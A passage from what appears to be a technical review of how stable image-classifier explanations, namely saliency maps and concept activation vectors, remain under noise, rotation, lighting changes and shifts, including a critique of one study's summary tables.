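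The summary tables contain errors as well. The highest retention ratios for any network and dataset are 88.1% under rotation, 0.6% under shifts, 9.0% under brightening, 94.4% under noise and 11.7% under JPEG compression. A dataset that reached all five maxima would average 41%, yet the tables list ImageNet's average as 63.3%. The supplement by Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar shows that 63.3% is the average for rotation and noise alone. Over all five changes, ImageNet's average is about 25%, slightly below COCO's, so ImageNet no longer has the most stable predictions. The published rotation average of 30.9% also seems wrong, because it can be reproduced only by counting ImageNet as zero. The supplement's figures give 49%.

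The statement that every condition has at least 553 scored pairs also cannot be right, because several CIFAR-10 conditions keep fewer than 0.1% of 10,000 images, or fewer than ten pairs.

These tiny ratios look suspicious. In FASS, fewer than 0.1% of ImageNet photographs keep their label after a 20-pixel shift. In *Consistent Evidence, Robust Recognition* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026), ResNet-50 still classified 72.6% of shifted ImageNet photographs correctly, compared with 80.3% of the originals. That study shifted the images by cropping, whereas FASS fills the exposed strip with black, but this difference seems unlikely to explain such a large gap. A fault in the image processing is more likely. The scores for shifts, brightening and JPEG compression are best left aside, as is the general claim about geometric and photometric changes, which Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar themselves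 describe as mainly a comparison of rotation with noise.

For COCO, Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar replaced each network's final layer with a new 80-output layer and did not fine-tune it. An untrained output has no connection with "car" or "dog", so a map for it explains an arbitrary score, despite their argument that the lack of training does not matter because the same layer processes both versions of an image. On CIFAR-10, the networks kept their trained ImageNet outputs, but the enlarged images look very unlike ImageNet photographs.

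The next table shows the ImageNet composites from the main paper beside averages calculated for this reference from the supplement's individual conditions.

| Method | Main paper | Supplement, all five changes | Rotation only | Noise only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.72 | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.88 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.46 | 0.53 | 0.48 | 0.67 |
| GradientSHAP | 0.43 | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.58 |
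| LIME | 0.33 | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.50 |

The first two columns should agree but don't. The main paper lists Grad-CAM's least stable network on ImageNet at 0.79, which is higher than the 0.72 it reports as the average for all four networks. Neither the preprint nor the workshop version corrects this. An online summary by Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar gives averages over the three collections (Grad-CAM 0.718, Integrated Gradients 0.509, GradientSHAP 0.479, LIME 0.407) that match the supplement.

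Despite all of this, Grad-CAM still ranks first in each of the 24 combinations of network and dataset under rotation or noise. The noise results are the most convincing evidence, since noise doesn't move the image content and about 71% of ImageNet photographs kept their label. The lower rankings are less secure. In the supplement, LIME ranks slightly ahead of GradientSHAP on COCO, and on CIFAR-10 noise disturbs Integrated Gradients slightly more than rotation does (0.42 for noise, 0.44 for rotation), although the main paper describes rotation as consistently worse.

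Which network is most stable also depends on the saliency method, as Elangovan and Ting found for chest X-rays. Under noise on ImageNet, ViT-B/16 scores highest of the four networks with Integrated Gradients (0.77) but lowest with Grad-CAM (0.82), so Grad-CAM's advantage for that network is only 0.05.

### Rotation and lighting with aligned maps

An older, smaller experiment did realign the maps. In *Robustness of Visual Explanations to Common Data Augmentation Methods* (2023), Tětková and Hansen rotated, shifted and rescaled ImageNet photographs, and changed their brightness, hue and saturation. They set the range of each change so that one end lowered the probability of the correct class by about 10%.

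They then plotted two curves over this range, one for the correlation between the maps and one for the class probability, and divided the area under the first by the area under the second. A score of 1 means that the map is as steady as the prediction. These are some of their results for ResNet-50 on 391 correctly classified photographs:

| Method | Brightness | Rotation | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|
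| Gradient | 0.468 | 0.127 | 0.246 |
| Gradient × input | 0.330 | 0.126 | 0.245 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.478 | 0.209 | 0.327 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 1.005 | 0.819 | 0.875 |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | 0.923 | 0.796 | 0.792 |

Even after realignment, rotation damages the gradient map far more than a brightness change does, so the map's movement can't fully explain the loss. Some of the loss probably comes from interpolation, which lowers a grainy map's correlation with the original. But a shift needs little or no interpolation, and the gradient still scores only 0.246 there.

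In the first two rows, multiplying the gradient by the pixel values lowers the score for brightness from 0.468 to 0.330 but barely changes the scores for rotation, shifts and hue (0.442 and 0.443 for hue). Changing the brightness changes the multiplier directly, as in the example with two pixels. Integrated Gradients has a similar multiplier, which may be why averaging the slopes clearly raises its score for hue, to 0.636, but hardly raises it for brightness.

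Guided Backpropagation discards negative signals during the backward pass, which gives clean and very steady maps. Tětková and Hansen tested faithfulness by blacking out the most highlighted pixels and recording how fast the class probability fell. Guided Backpropagation did poorly, consistent with earlier work that found it largely reconstructs the image and depends little on the model. Layer-wise relevance propagation divides the class score among the units of each layer in turn, back to the pixels. All three versions in the experiment did well on faithfulness, and the version in the table was also nearly as steady as Guided Backpropagation. Pixel-level saliency maps can therefore be stable and still reflect the model, at least for this network and this test of faithfulness.

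### Why a coarse map is steadier

Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar suggest that Grad-CAM's coarse grid acts as a low-pass filter, removing fine variation and keeping broad patterns. This is plausible because each cell depends on a large region of the photograph, so independent errors in single pixels partly cancel out. Enlarging the grid then fills more than 50,000 pixels with values interpolated from 49 numbers. If those 49 numbers keep roughly the same order, so do the pixels, which produces a high rank correlation. The top-100 overlap is lower because moving the map's peak by a few pixels is enough to replace many of the 100 highest-valued pixels.

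FASS does not test this explanation. One could do so by averaging each Integrated Gradients map over the same 49 cells and scoring it again. If the new score matched Grad-CAM's, resolution would be the main reason for the difference, but if it were still lower, the use of late activations would matter as well. Some of Grad-CAM's 0.88 under noise may reflect only that smooth maps resemble one another, which this test or a comparison with the maps of other photographs could help check.

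Grad-CAM's map is coarse. A headlight 20 pixels wide fits inside one cell, together with parts of the bumper and the grille, so the map can show that the front of the car mattered but can't separate the headlight from what surrounds it. Integrated Gradients appears to offer that detail, but its individual bright pixels are not a reliable guide either when about 89 of its 100 highest values change with the image. For the dusk photograph, Grad-CAM's coarser but more stable map is more useful.

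Methods built on the same coarse grid still differ. Sarkar, Bora and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Noise Robustness of Class Activation Maps*, compared six of them on four networks and five collections of 1,000 images each. They divided each image into patches, ranked the patches by average importance, and measured how stable the ranking remained under noise, blur, compression and adversarial attacks. Their robustness score is the product of consistency and responsiveness. Consistency is the median agreement between rankings when the predicted class stays the same. Responsiveness measures how well low agreement identifies cases where the predicted class has changed, with 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect identification.

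With ResNet-50 on ImageNet under Gaussian noise, Grad-CAM++ scored 0.42, Grad-CAM 0.37 and EigenCAM 0.22. EigenCAM maps the dominant pattern in the activations, regardless of the predicted class. Its maps hardly change even when the prediction does, and Sarkar and colleagues rightly count this against it. But its low score is puzzling, because under their formula a map that never changed would have a consistency near 1 and a responsiveness of 0.5, so it would score about 0.5 and beat Grad-CAM++.

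Because the score is a product, it also doesn't show how much stability Grad-CAM loses to noise. Sarkar and colleagues tested three noise strengths, but the figures for medium and high strength are identical for every method and every kind of noise, so we can't tell from them whether maps deteriorate gradually or suddenly.

### Averaging away the noise

SmoothGrad averages the gradient over copies of the photograph with added Gaussian noise, without changing the network. Averaging over noise with standard deviation σ multiplies the ripple's slope by exp(−(1000σ)²/2). With σ = 0.003, less than one grey level, that factor is 0.011, which nearly removes the ripple's slope. Using a finite number of copies adds random error to this slope. The error is about 0.1 with 50 copies, and halving it takes four times as many.

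Smoothing of this kind lowered sensitivity and usually improved faithfulness in the experiments of Yeh and colleagues. FASS did not include SmoothGrad. SmoothGrad is also aimed only at grain, which it imitates by adding independent noise to each pixel. This noise does not imitate a lamp that brightens the whole car or a camera that tilts.

SmoothGrad averages the gradients of a classifier's score over noisy copies of an image. This equals the gradient of the average score, so the map exactly describes a classifier that averages its score over those copies. If the original classifier relies on fine patterns that the noise destroys, the smoothed map will leave them out.

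Gan and colleagues use a related smoothing method. They estimate a range for each pixel's median importance and build the map from these ranges, so a few extreme copies distort it less than they would a plain mean. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* changes Integrated Gradients itself. In its tests on six networks, the middle half of the new method's scores did not overlap with any competitor's on max-sensitivity, the local Lipschitz estimate or relative input stability. Relative input stability measures proportional changes, so smaller importance scores alone do not explain the gain.

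### Training for steadier maps

Adversarial training addresses the problem closer to its source by changing the classifier. It replaces training images with slightly altered versions that increase the current network's error the most. If the score contained a ripple for every pixel, such an alteration could add 150 to the score, so training would strongly favor flatter ripples. A single ripple of height 0.001 would probably survive, because it has almost no effect on any output. Adversarial training should therefore make gradients steadier overall, without guaranteeing a steady value for each pixel. FASS used standard pretrained networks, so it did not measure this improvement.

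Ordinary data augmentation, which means training on randomly rotated, brightened or otherwise altered images, did not make saliency maps much more stable. Tětková and Hansen trained one ResNet-50 with a broad set of augmentations and another with only cropping, flipping and erasing. The two networks' maps were about equally stable under brightness changes. Augmentation trains a network to classify altered images correctly, but it doesn't require the network to use the same evidence each time.

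Jiao and colleagues add that requirement as a penalty during training. They divide a photograph into 16 regions and search for the ones that best support the prediction, adding them one at a time until the selected regions alone give the predicted class a score of 0.7. They then flip the photograph horizontally. The penalty grows if, at any step, another region of the flipped image supports the class better than the mirror image of the region chosen originally, or if all the mirrored regions together score below 0.7. They exclude photographs that the network classifies wrongly or with low confidence, and those where the selected regions cover too much of the image.

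On ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, the penalty raised stability from 0.14 to 0.27 for ViT-B/16 and from 0.15 to 0.23 for the larger ViT-L/16. Accuracy fell by less than 0.3 percentage points. Two earlier penalties based on gradient maps left stability at 0.13 to 0.15 and lowered accuracy by at least one percentage point. The new penalty also improved faithfulness, raising the average class probability for ViT-B/16 from 0.45 to 0.68 when Jiao and colleagues revealed the highlighted regions of an image first.

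The stability figure measures overlap before and after a horizontal flip, the same change used in the paper's training example, so it does not directly test stability under rotation. It also penalizes large highlighted areas. In a separate measurement on the full ImageNet collection, the highlighted area for ViT-B/16 shrank from 55% to 31% of the image, so part of the increase may come from smaller areas rather than better agreement. Accuracy on rotated photographs rose by 0.7 points for ResNet-50 and fell by 0.2 for ConvNeXt-B. The benefit was mixed when the team tested how well a gradient-based map located the object, so the training seems to help most with the kind of explanation it was built around.

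### What a stability guarantee covers

These gains are all averages over test images. In *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions*, Jin, Xue and colleagues (2025) provide a stronger result, a guarantee for an individual explanation, but for a different kind of stability. They treat an explanation as a set of selected image patches, with the rest of the image masked out. In their example, the patches selected by LIME are enough for a Vision Transformer to recognise a loggerhead sea turtle, but revealing three more patches changes the model's prediction to "coral reef".

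Their stability rate is the probability that the prediction stays the same when up to r additional patches, chosen at random, become visible:

τᵣ = Pr[f(x ⊙ α′) = f(x ⊙ α)].

Here α is the original selection, α′ the enlarged one, and x ⊙ α the image with everything outside the selection masked. Checking every enlargement would take far too long, so Jin and colleagues test a random sample and use the share that leave the prediction unchanged as their estimate. To be within ε of the true rate with probability at least 1 − δ, they need ln(2/δ)/(2ε²) samples. For an error of 5 percentage points and 95% confidence, that is 738 samples, regardless of the network or the number of patches. If 59 random enlargements all leave the prediction unchanged, we can be 95% confident that at most 5% of all enlargements would change it.

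Earlier guarantees of this kind applied only to heavily smoothed classifiers, which lose accuracy. The sampling method works on any classifier, but Jin and colleagues find that mild smoothing can still help. Their smoothing hides patches at random, keeping each one visible with probability λ, and averages the predictions. This multiplies the gap between 1 and their theoretical lower bound on the stability rate by λ, so a bound of 0.6 becomes 0.8 when λ is 0.5. The result holds only for the smoothed classifier and a simplified version of the problem.

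None of this limits how much a saliency map can change when the photograph becomes grainy. To apply the method to the parked car, one would calculate the rate separately for the noon and dusk photographs. If both rates were high, both selections of patches would reliably support "car", even if one consisted of headlights and the other of wheels.

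## Concept vectors read from a network's layers

A concept vector represents a property such as "headlight" as a direction in the activations of one layer. How much the sensor noise in a photograph affects the explanation depends on what the researcher computes from the activations and on the example images she used to find the direction.

### From example pictures to a TCAV score

Kim and colleagues call their method TCAV, short for testing with concept activation vectors. To find out whether headlights matter for the class "car", a researcher takes these steps:

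1. Collect pictures that show headlights, and a set of random pictures.
2. Run both sets through the network and record the activations at one chosen layer.
3. Fit a linear classifier that separates the two sets of activations with a flat boundary.
4. Take the direction perpendicular to that boundary, pointing towards the headlight side, as the concept vector v.
5. For each photograph of a car, compute how fast the "car" score rises as the activations move along v.
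6. Report the share of car photographs for which this rate is positive.

Let h(x) be the activations of photograph x at the chosen layer, and let g be the rest of the network, which computes the class score from them. The rate in step 5 is the directional derivative

S(x) = ∇g(h(x)) · v,

and the TCAV score is the share of the class's photographs with S(x) > 0. A score near 1 means that moving towards "headlight" almost always raises the "car" score, and a score near 0.5 means that it has no consistent effect.

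### Presence and importance

The linear classifier from step 3 can also be applied to a single photograph. Its output is v · h(x) + b, where b is a constant from the fit, and is positive when the activations lie on the headlight side of the boundary. This output measures whether the concept is present in the activations, whereas S(x) measures whether the class score responds to it. For example, a network may detect number plates reliably without using them to compute the class score.

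If noise moves the activations by Δ, the presence score changes by v · Δ. When v has length 1, this is the length of Δ times the cosine of the angle between v and Δ. Suppose the noon photograph of the car has a presence score of 0.5 for "headlight", and grain moves its activations by a Δ of length 4 whose cosine with v is −0.2. The score falls by 0.8 to −0.3, and "headlight" disappears from the list of concepts. If Δ were half as long in the same direction, the score would fall only to 0.1 and "headlight" would stay on the list.

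Importance has no such safety margin, because S(x) depends on a gradient. If v is (0.6, 0.8) and the gradient is (1, −0.5), S(x) is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. If grain then switches off a ReLU unit in a later layer and the gradient becomes (0.5, −0.5), S(x) drops to −0.1. The headlight now appears to count against "car", even if the activations at the chosen layer have hardly changed.

At ResNet-50's last convolutional layer, noise cannot change S(x), just as it cannot change Grad-CAM's weights. But S(x) is also the same for every photograph there, so the TCAV score can only be 0 or 1.

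At other layers, the class-level score averages out much of the gradient noise. Suppose S(x) is positive for 800 of 1,000 car photographs, and grain reverses its sign for a random tenth of all 1,000. About 80 photographs turn negative and 20 turn positive, so the TCAV score moves from 0.80 to 0.74 although 100 individual explanations have reversed. If the score had started at 0.50, it would have stayed about the same. A steady TCAV score is therefore weak evidence that the explanation of any one photograph is steady.

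### Regions instead of a flat boundary

A flat boundary doesn't suit every concept. *Concept Activation Regions* (Crabbé and van der Schaar, 2022) gives the example of a network that distinguishes tigers, lions, cows and zebras. If tigers and zebras sit at opposite corners of a square in the layer's activations, with lions and cows at the other two, no straight line separates the striped animals from the plain ones, though the network may still encode stripes perfectly well.

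Their method, CAR, replaces the boundary with a region built from a kernel, a function that measures how close two sets of activations are. A common choice is

κ(h₁, h₂) = exp(−γ²‖h₁ − h₂‖²),

where γ sets how quickly closeness fades with distance. The average closeness to the striped examples, minus the average closeness to the plain ones, gives a concept density that is positive around each cluster of striped animals. In practice a support vector classifier draws the region, using a weighted selection of the examples. The TCAR score is the share of a class's photographs whose activations fall inside the region.

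The TCAR score does not use gradients, so gradient noise cannot affect it. Crabbé and van der Schaar present it as a measure of a concept's importance, but by the distinction above it measures the concept's presence. If a network detected wheels but did not use them to classify images, its TCAR score for "wheel" in the class "car" would still be high.

The kernel has its own weakness under noise because closeness falls quickly with distance, from 0.37 at 1/γ to about 0.0001 at 3/γ. If grain carries a photograph's activations far from those of all the examples, the classifier's constant almost entirely determines whether it detects the concept. But the kernel depends only on distances, so the result would not change if grain shifted all activations, including those of the examples, by the same amount. Real grain is less regular, but this is a reason to take the example pictures with the same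 camera as the photographs to be explained.

On photographs of 200 bird species with 112 concepts, Crabbé and van der Schaar compared TCAR and TCAV scores with the true share of each species' photographs that show the concept. The correlation was 0.86 for TCAR and 0.52 for TCAV. This comparison favours TCAR, which also measures how often a concept is present. TCAV measures how sensitive the network's prediction is to the concept, so its low correlation may only mean that the network doesn't use every visible property of a bird.

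They then cut out the birds and placed them on random backgrounds. TCAR's correlation fell only slightly, from 0.86 to 0.82. They did not repeat the test with TCAV, so the result doesn't show which method loses more when the background changes. A correlation over whole classes also hides changes in single photographs, just as the TCAV score does. In a harsher test on handwritten digits, they altered every image to disturb the network's prediction as much as possible, changing each pixel by less than 0.1. The correlation fell from 0.99 to 0.90. Without knowing how many predictions changed, it's hard to say whether the explanations should have stayed steady.

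### Testing the vectors on altered images

The most direct measurements of nuisances are for concept vectors. Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025), in *Probing the Probes*, built vectors for 148 kinds of object in ResNet-50, from 50 pictures with the object and 50 without. They then mirrored the test images, removed the colour, added Gaussian noise or replaced the background, none of which should change whether a horse is in the picture. Their robustness score for a concept is

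R = 1 − (1/N) Σ |v · Δzᵢ| / ‖Δzᵢ‖,

where Δzᵢ is the change in the activations of image i, N is the number of images and v has length 1. Each term in the sum is the absolute cosine between the concept vector and the change. R is 1 if the activations always move at right angles to v, and 0 if they always move along it.

The table lists five ways of building the vector. "Classifier" is a linear separator, as in TCAV, and "pattern" is the difference between the average activations with and without the concept. "Segmentation" fits the vector to the object's outline, "mixed" averages the classifier and segmentation vectors, and "joint" fits one vector for both classification and segmentation. The pooled versions use the same weight for a channel at every position in the image. The first two columns of numbers show how often the vector correctly detects the concept, where guessing would score 0.5.

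| Vector | Accuracy | Accuracy, new backgrounds | R, mirrored | R, noise | R, grayscale | R, new backgrounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier | 0.829 | 0.551 | 0.989 | 0.978 | 0.982 | 0.938 |
| Joint | 0.815 | 0.544 | 0.994 | 0.985 | 0.988 | 0.961 |
| Mixed | 0.831 | 0.571 | 0.992 | 0.978 | 0.985 | 0.957 |
| Pattern | 0.804 | 0.535 | 0.983 | 0.963 | 0.975 | 0.908 |
| Segmentation | 0.633 | 0.590 | 0.996 | 0.986 | 0.991 | 0.990 |
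| Classifier, pooled | 0.848 | 0.571 | 0.995 | 0.980 | 0.980 | 0.957 |
| Joint, pooled | 0.821 | 0.547 | 0.996 | 0.980 | 0.982 | 0.956 |
| Mixed, pooled | 0.848 | 0.586 | 0.996 | 0.982 | 0.984 | 0.968 |
| Pattern, pooled | 0.823 | 0.539 | 0.993 | 0.964 | 0.967 | 0.913 |
| Segmentation, pooled | 0.728 | 0.607 | 0.998 | 0.991 | 0.993 | 0.993 |

Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues describe these robustness values as high, but a random vector, which represents no concept, would score higher. In a space with many dimensions, two random directions are nearly perpendicular, with an average absolute cosine of about √(2/(πd)) for d dimensions. At the usual image size, the layer they used has 2,048 channels of 7 by 7 cells, or 100,352 dimensions, so the average cosine is 0.0025 and a random vector scores about 0.997 whichever way the activations move. Under noise, the classifier vector's average cosine is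 0.022, roughly nine times as large.

Only the pooled segmentation vector under mirroring, at 0.998, reaches the random level. That score is unremarkable, because a random pooled vector would also score close to 1. Pooling adds up each channel over all positions, and mirroring hardly changes those sums.

Concept vectors can still be useful even though image changes affect them. A useful vector has to lie among the directions in which activations vary, and image changes move activations in some of those directions too. But the same value of R can mean different things, because R leaves out how far the activations move and how close the image was to the boundary. In the headlight example, R is 0.8 both when the concept disappears and when a movement half as large leaves it in place.

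A high R can be misleading. When the background is replaced, the classifier vector still has an R of 0.938, but its accuracy falls from 0.829 to 0.551, barely better than guessing. A more useful score would divide the shift v · Δz by the usual gap in presence score between pictures with and without the concept. A result of 0.1 would mean that noise had moved the image a tenth of the way from "horse" to "no horse".

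Another experiment suggests that new backgrounds do so much harm because concept vectors respond partly to a concept's usual surroundings. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues collected pictures without a horse that the "horse" vector had wrongly classified as containing one, and used them as the positive examples for a second vector. Across all 148 concepts, vectors built this way reached an average accuracy of 74%, against 81% for the originals, even though their positive examples didn't contain the concept. The average cosine between the two vectors for a concept was 0.62. Some of this similarity arises because the first vector was used to select the pictures for the second. But their visualisations also support the explanation, since the "car" vector responds to roads and vegetation as well as cars.

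### Chance in the choice of random pictures

A concept vector can change even when the photograph stays the same, because a different set of random pictures gives a different boundary. Wenkmann and Garreau (2026), in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, measured this variation by summing the variances of the vector's entries over repeated runs. They proved that, under mild conditions, the total falls in proportion to 1/N, where N is now the number of random pictures. Ten times as many pictures cut the variance to a tenth and the typical error to about a third. Their experiments on several image networks, with concepts such as "striped" and "dotted", agree with this rate. The variance of S(x) for a single photograph falls at the same rate.

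The variance of the TCAV score, by contrast, often falls at first and then levels off, and a user may get 0.7 in one run and 0.5 in the next. Wenkmann and Garreau attribute this to borderline photographs, for which S(x) is close to zero and a tiny change in the vector reverses the sign. Averaging over the class doesn't help much, because the photographs differ in grain but share the same vector, and an error in that vector can reverse many signs at once.

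The levelling off is permanent only for photographs whose S(x) would be exactly zero with unlimited random pictures. If a photograph's true value is 0.01 and the typical error is 0.1 with 100 random pictures, the sign is wrong in 46% of runs with 100 pictures, 43% with 300 and 16% with 10,000. The experiments used at most 300 pictures, and in that range the sign for such a photograph appears never to settle.

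For a stable TCAV score, Wenkmann and Garreau recommend splitting the random pictures into several sets, computing a score with each and averaging the scores, as Kim and colleagues had already suggested. The variance of the average is inversely proportional to the number of runs. However, smaller sets make noisier vectors, which make the sign of a borderline photograph more random. The averaged score can therefore be stable but too close to 0.5.

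### Different collections and correlated concepts

Adding more random pictures from the same source cannot correct a bias in that source. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (2023), Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues built vectors for 32 concepts twice, using two labelled photograph collections, ADE20k and Pascal, and the same network, which classifies scenes such as "bedroom". Both versions of a vector usually detected their concept well, but the cosine similarity between them was below 0.1 on average. It was 0.267 for "ceiling" and −0.024 for "rock". The researchers suspect that the vectors differ because the collections contain different things. Dogs, for example, appear in 12% of the Pascal photographs and 0.5% of those in ADE20k.

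Two nearly perpendicular vectors can both detect ceilings because a layer contains many clues to a ceiling, and the vector from each picture collection relies on different ones. If most of the headlight pictures were taken at night, darkness would be a clue to headlights, and the "headlight" vector would respond to lighting. Ramaswamy and colleagues sensibly advise using example pictures that resemble the network's training data, but this won't separate concepts that also occur together in that data.

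Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026), in *ICON decomposition*, tested such mixtures under controlled conditions. They used a skin-lesion classifier trained without any images that had a microscope lens in view. They then added the lens to some of the images used to compute the explanation, raising its correlation with melanoma in steps from 0.30 to 0.94. The network did not change, but the lens's share of the total importance rose to as much as 12% for a linear probe, which scores a concept by how well a linear model can predict it from the activations. In a similar test, with another network and a timestamp absent from its training images, the timestamp's share under ordinary concept vectors ranged from 0.5% to 11% depending on the set of images used.

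The paper's own method, ICON, considers all concepts and the class label together. It finds combinations of concepts that vary with combinations of activations, then assigns each concept the variance it explains, starting with the strongest. Variance that two concepts share goes to the stronger one. ICON gave the unseen lens and the unseen timestamp less than 1% of the importance in the last two layers. For networks that had learned the lens as a shortcut, its share of the importance rose to 43% in the class scores.

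The rule for shared variance is a convention, as Rane and colleagues acknowledge. If the network uses both headlights and the grille, and the two nearly always appear together, the weaker one gets too little credit. ICON also measures how much of a layer's variation goes with a concept. In the middle layers, this is closer to measuring the concept's presence than its effect on the class score. ICON reduces false alarms from correlated concepts, but nobody has yet tested whether its shares stay the same when the images become grainy.

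### Patterns as a remedy for noise

A separator's weights can point in a different direction from the concept even when the collection of example images isn't misleading. Suppose a layer has two activations, a₁ = t + n and a₂ = n, where t is 1 if the concept is present and −1 if it isn't, and n is a disturbance that affects both. Subtracting a₂ from a₁ cancels the disturbance and leaves t, so the best separator has weights (1, −1). But adding the concept to an image changes only a₁, so the concept's direction is (1, 0).

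In *Navigating Neural Space*, Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) therefore propose pattern-based vectors. Each entry of the vector is the covariance between one activation and the concept label, divided by the label's variance. When the label marks a concept as either present or absent, the vector points along the difference between the average activations for images with and without the concept, which is (1, 0) in the example. Multiplying one activation by ten also multiplies its entry in the vector by ten, whereas a separator's weight for that activation shrinks.

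They tested this by inserting concepts into images and measuring how the activations changed. The concepts included a timestamp on skin images and extra brightness in X-rays of hands. In all 13 convolutional layers of a VGG16 network, the pattern vector was closer to the true change than the separator's vector, but the separator was better at telling the two groups apart. An average of true changes is a difference of means, so the comparison favors the pattern vector. It is still the right comparison for TCAV, whose derivative is meant to follow the change that a concept causes. The cosine between the brightness vector and the "headlight" vector would show how far a change in lighting moves the headlight score.

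Pattern vectors have the lowest robustness to noise in the table of Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues. The two-activation example shows how this can happen. If grain adds the same amount to a₁ and a₂, the pattern's presence score changes but the separator's doesn't. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) draws the same distinction, with the separator marking where a concept can be detected and the pattern marking where it is. The two vectors agree only if everything else in the activations varies equally in all directions.

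The better vector therefore depends on whether the output is the concept's presence or its importance. For presence, a separator can cancel the kinds of noise found in the example pictures, but it may react badly to new kinds. For importance, the pattern is usually better. If the class score used only a₂, which carries no information about the concept on its own, the separator would give a sensitivity of −1, while the pattern would correctly give 0.

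Difference-of-means vectors also take little computing time to calculate, and in a comparison by Wenkmann and Garreau on tabular data, they varied least for a given amount of computing time. *A High-Resolution Landscape Dataset for Concept-Based XAI* (de la Brosse, Garreau and colleagues, 2026) uses them for drone images, partly because they are less sensitive to noise in the concept examples. But an average includes everything the concept pictures have in common. If most horses stand on grass, the pattern for "horse" includes grass, and adding more pictures of the same kind won't remove it. In the timestamp test of Rane and colleagues, the pattern-based vector gave the unseen timestamp about 9% of the importance.

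### Concepts from sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder finds concepts without labelled examples. It learns to rebuild a layer's activations from a set of features, only a few of which are active for any one image. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) explains that there are more features than activations, and that in vision networks the features can correspond to object parts, textures and other recognisable properties. The encoder separates the activations into features and determines which are active, and the decoder uses a set of patterns to turn those features back into activations.

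Many versions keep only the k strongest features, so a small change in strength can replace one concept with another. If the weakest feature kept has a strength of 0.52 and the strongest one dropped has a strength of 0.50, a change of 0.03 in their difference is enough to swap them.

In the closest experiment, from *Mechanistic Interpretability with Sparse Autoencoder Neural Operators*, Tolooshams, Shen and Anandkumar (2025) moved a handwritten digit across an image and recorded the ten strongest features in each frame. A standard sparse autoencoder kept switching features as the digit moved. Their version stores a map of where each feature occurs, so it kept largely the same features and only their positions changed. Their noise test measures how well the autoencoder rebuilds image patches, not whether the same concepts stay active.

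*Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (2025) tests how well sparse-autoencoder features generalise to unfamiliar kinds of images, but good generalisation doesn't require the same features to be active each time. No published test seems to have measured whether an image classifier's sparse-autoencoder concepts stay the same under noise, blur or changes in lighting, though one may exist. A simple experiment on ImageNet-C would compare the features active for each clean image with those active for its corrupted copies.

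## Direct comparisons of saliency maps and concept explanations

If a network's output is exactly the same before and after a shift, any failure of the explanation to behave as it should comes from the explanation method alone. Crabbé and van der Schaar used such networks to test both saliency maps and concept probes, and proved under which conditions each should pass.

A convolutional network can be designed to be exactly invariant to shifts. Each convolutional layer applies the same small filters at every position, so if the image wraps around at its edges, shifting the image shifts the activations with it. This property is called equivariance. A global pooling layer then averages each channel over all positions. Shifting the activations does not change this average, so the pooled output and all later layers are invariant.

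### Why gradients move with the image

Let P be a matrix that rearranges the pixels of an image x, for example by a shift, a quarter turn or a reflection. Suppose the class score f satisfies f(Px) = f(x) for every image. Differentiating both sides with respect to x, with the chain rule on the left, gives

Pᵀ∇f(Px) = ∇f(x).

Transposing a rearrangement matrix gives the matrix that undoes the rearrangement, so multiplying both sides by P leaves

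∇f(Px) = P∇f(x).

If shifting an image never changes a classifier's score, the gradient map shifts with the image. For example, the score x₁x₂ + x₂x₃ + x₃x₁ stays the same when the three pixels shift in a circle. At (5, 1, 0) its gradient is (1, 5, 6). After a shift to the right, the image is (0, 5, 1) and the gradient is (6, 1, 5), which is the old gradient shifted to the right.

The proof holds only if f(Px) = f(x) for all images, not just the given photograph, because a gradient also depends on the score at neighbouring images.

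Integrated Gradients needs a further condition because it starts from a baseline image. For example, the score x₁x₂ stays the same when the two pixels swap places. With an unusual baseline of (1, 0), the contributions for the image (1, 2) are (0, 2). Swapping the pixels gives the image (2, 1), whose contributions should be (2, 0) but are (0.5, 1.5). They differ because the baseline stayed the same when the image changed, which altered the path between them.

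The problem disappears if the rearrangement leaves the baseline unchanged. Each point on the new path is then a rearranged point from the old path, and its gradient is the old gradient rearranged in the same way. A black image, or any other image of uniform colour, is unchanged by every rearrangement of pixels. Crabbé and van der Schaar prove the same result for methods that replace one pixel at a time with its baseline value and record the drop in the score.

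A baseline may also transform with the image. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) assumes this when it proves that its own path method is equivariant to quarter turns and reflections. By the same reasoning, using a blurred copy of the image as the baseline would not break the equivariance of ordinary Integrated Gradients, provided the blur treats all positions and directions alike.

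Integrated Gradients also multiplies two lists of numbers pixel by pixel, which is compatible with P only if P moves pixel values without mixing them. A 45-degree rotation mixes them through interpolation, so the proof covers quarter turns but not the small tilts of a hand-held camera.

### Why the layer decides for concepts

A concept probe computes its output from a layer's activations h(x). If h(Px) = h(x), the output is the same for x and Px, whether the probe uses a flat boundary (CAV), a curved region (CAR) or any other fixed rule.

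When a layer's activations shift with the image, the output of a concept probe on that layer may change. Suppose a layer has one channel and two positions, and a CAV probe has weights (1, 0) and a constant of −1. Activations of (3, 0) give a score of 2, so the concept is detected. After a shift, the activations are (0, 3) and the score is −1, so the concept is not detected, although the layer contains the same pattern one position to the right.

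A linear probe on such a layer gives the same result after a shift if it weights a channel equally at every position. In the example, weights of (0.5, 0.5) give 0.5 both times. The pooled concept vectors that Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues tested have this form. A similar remedy works for the simplest version of CAR, which compares an image's average closeness to the two groups of example pictures. If each group contains every shifted copy of its pictures, shifting the explained image changes which copies it is close to, but not its average closeness to either group.

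These proofs are about whether a concept is present. The same chain rule extends them to the sensitivity behind the TCAV score, although Crabbé and van der Schaar do not test this. On an invariant layer, an image and its shifted copy have the same sensitivity. On an equivariant layer followed by global pooling, the gradient shifts with the activations but the concept vector does not, so the sensitivity can change unless the vector has equal weights across positions.

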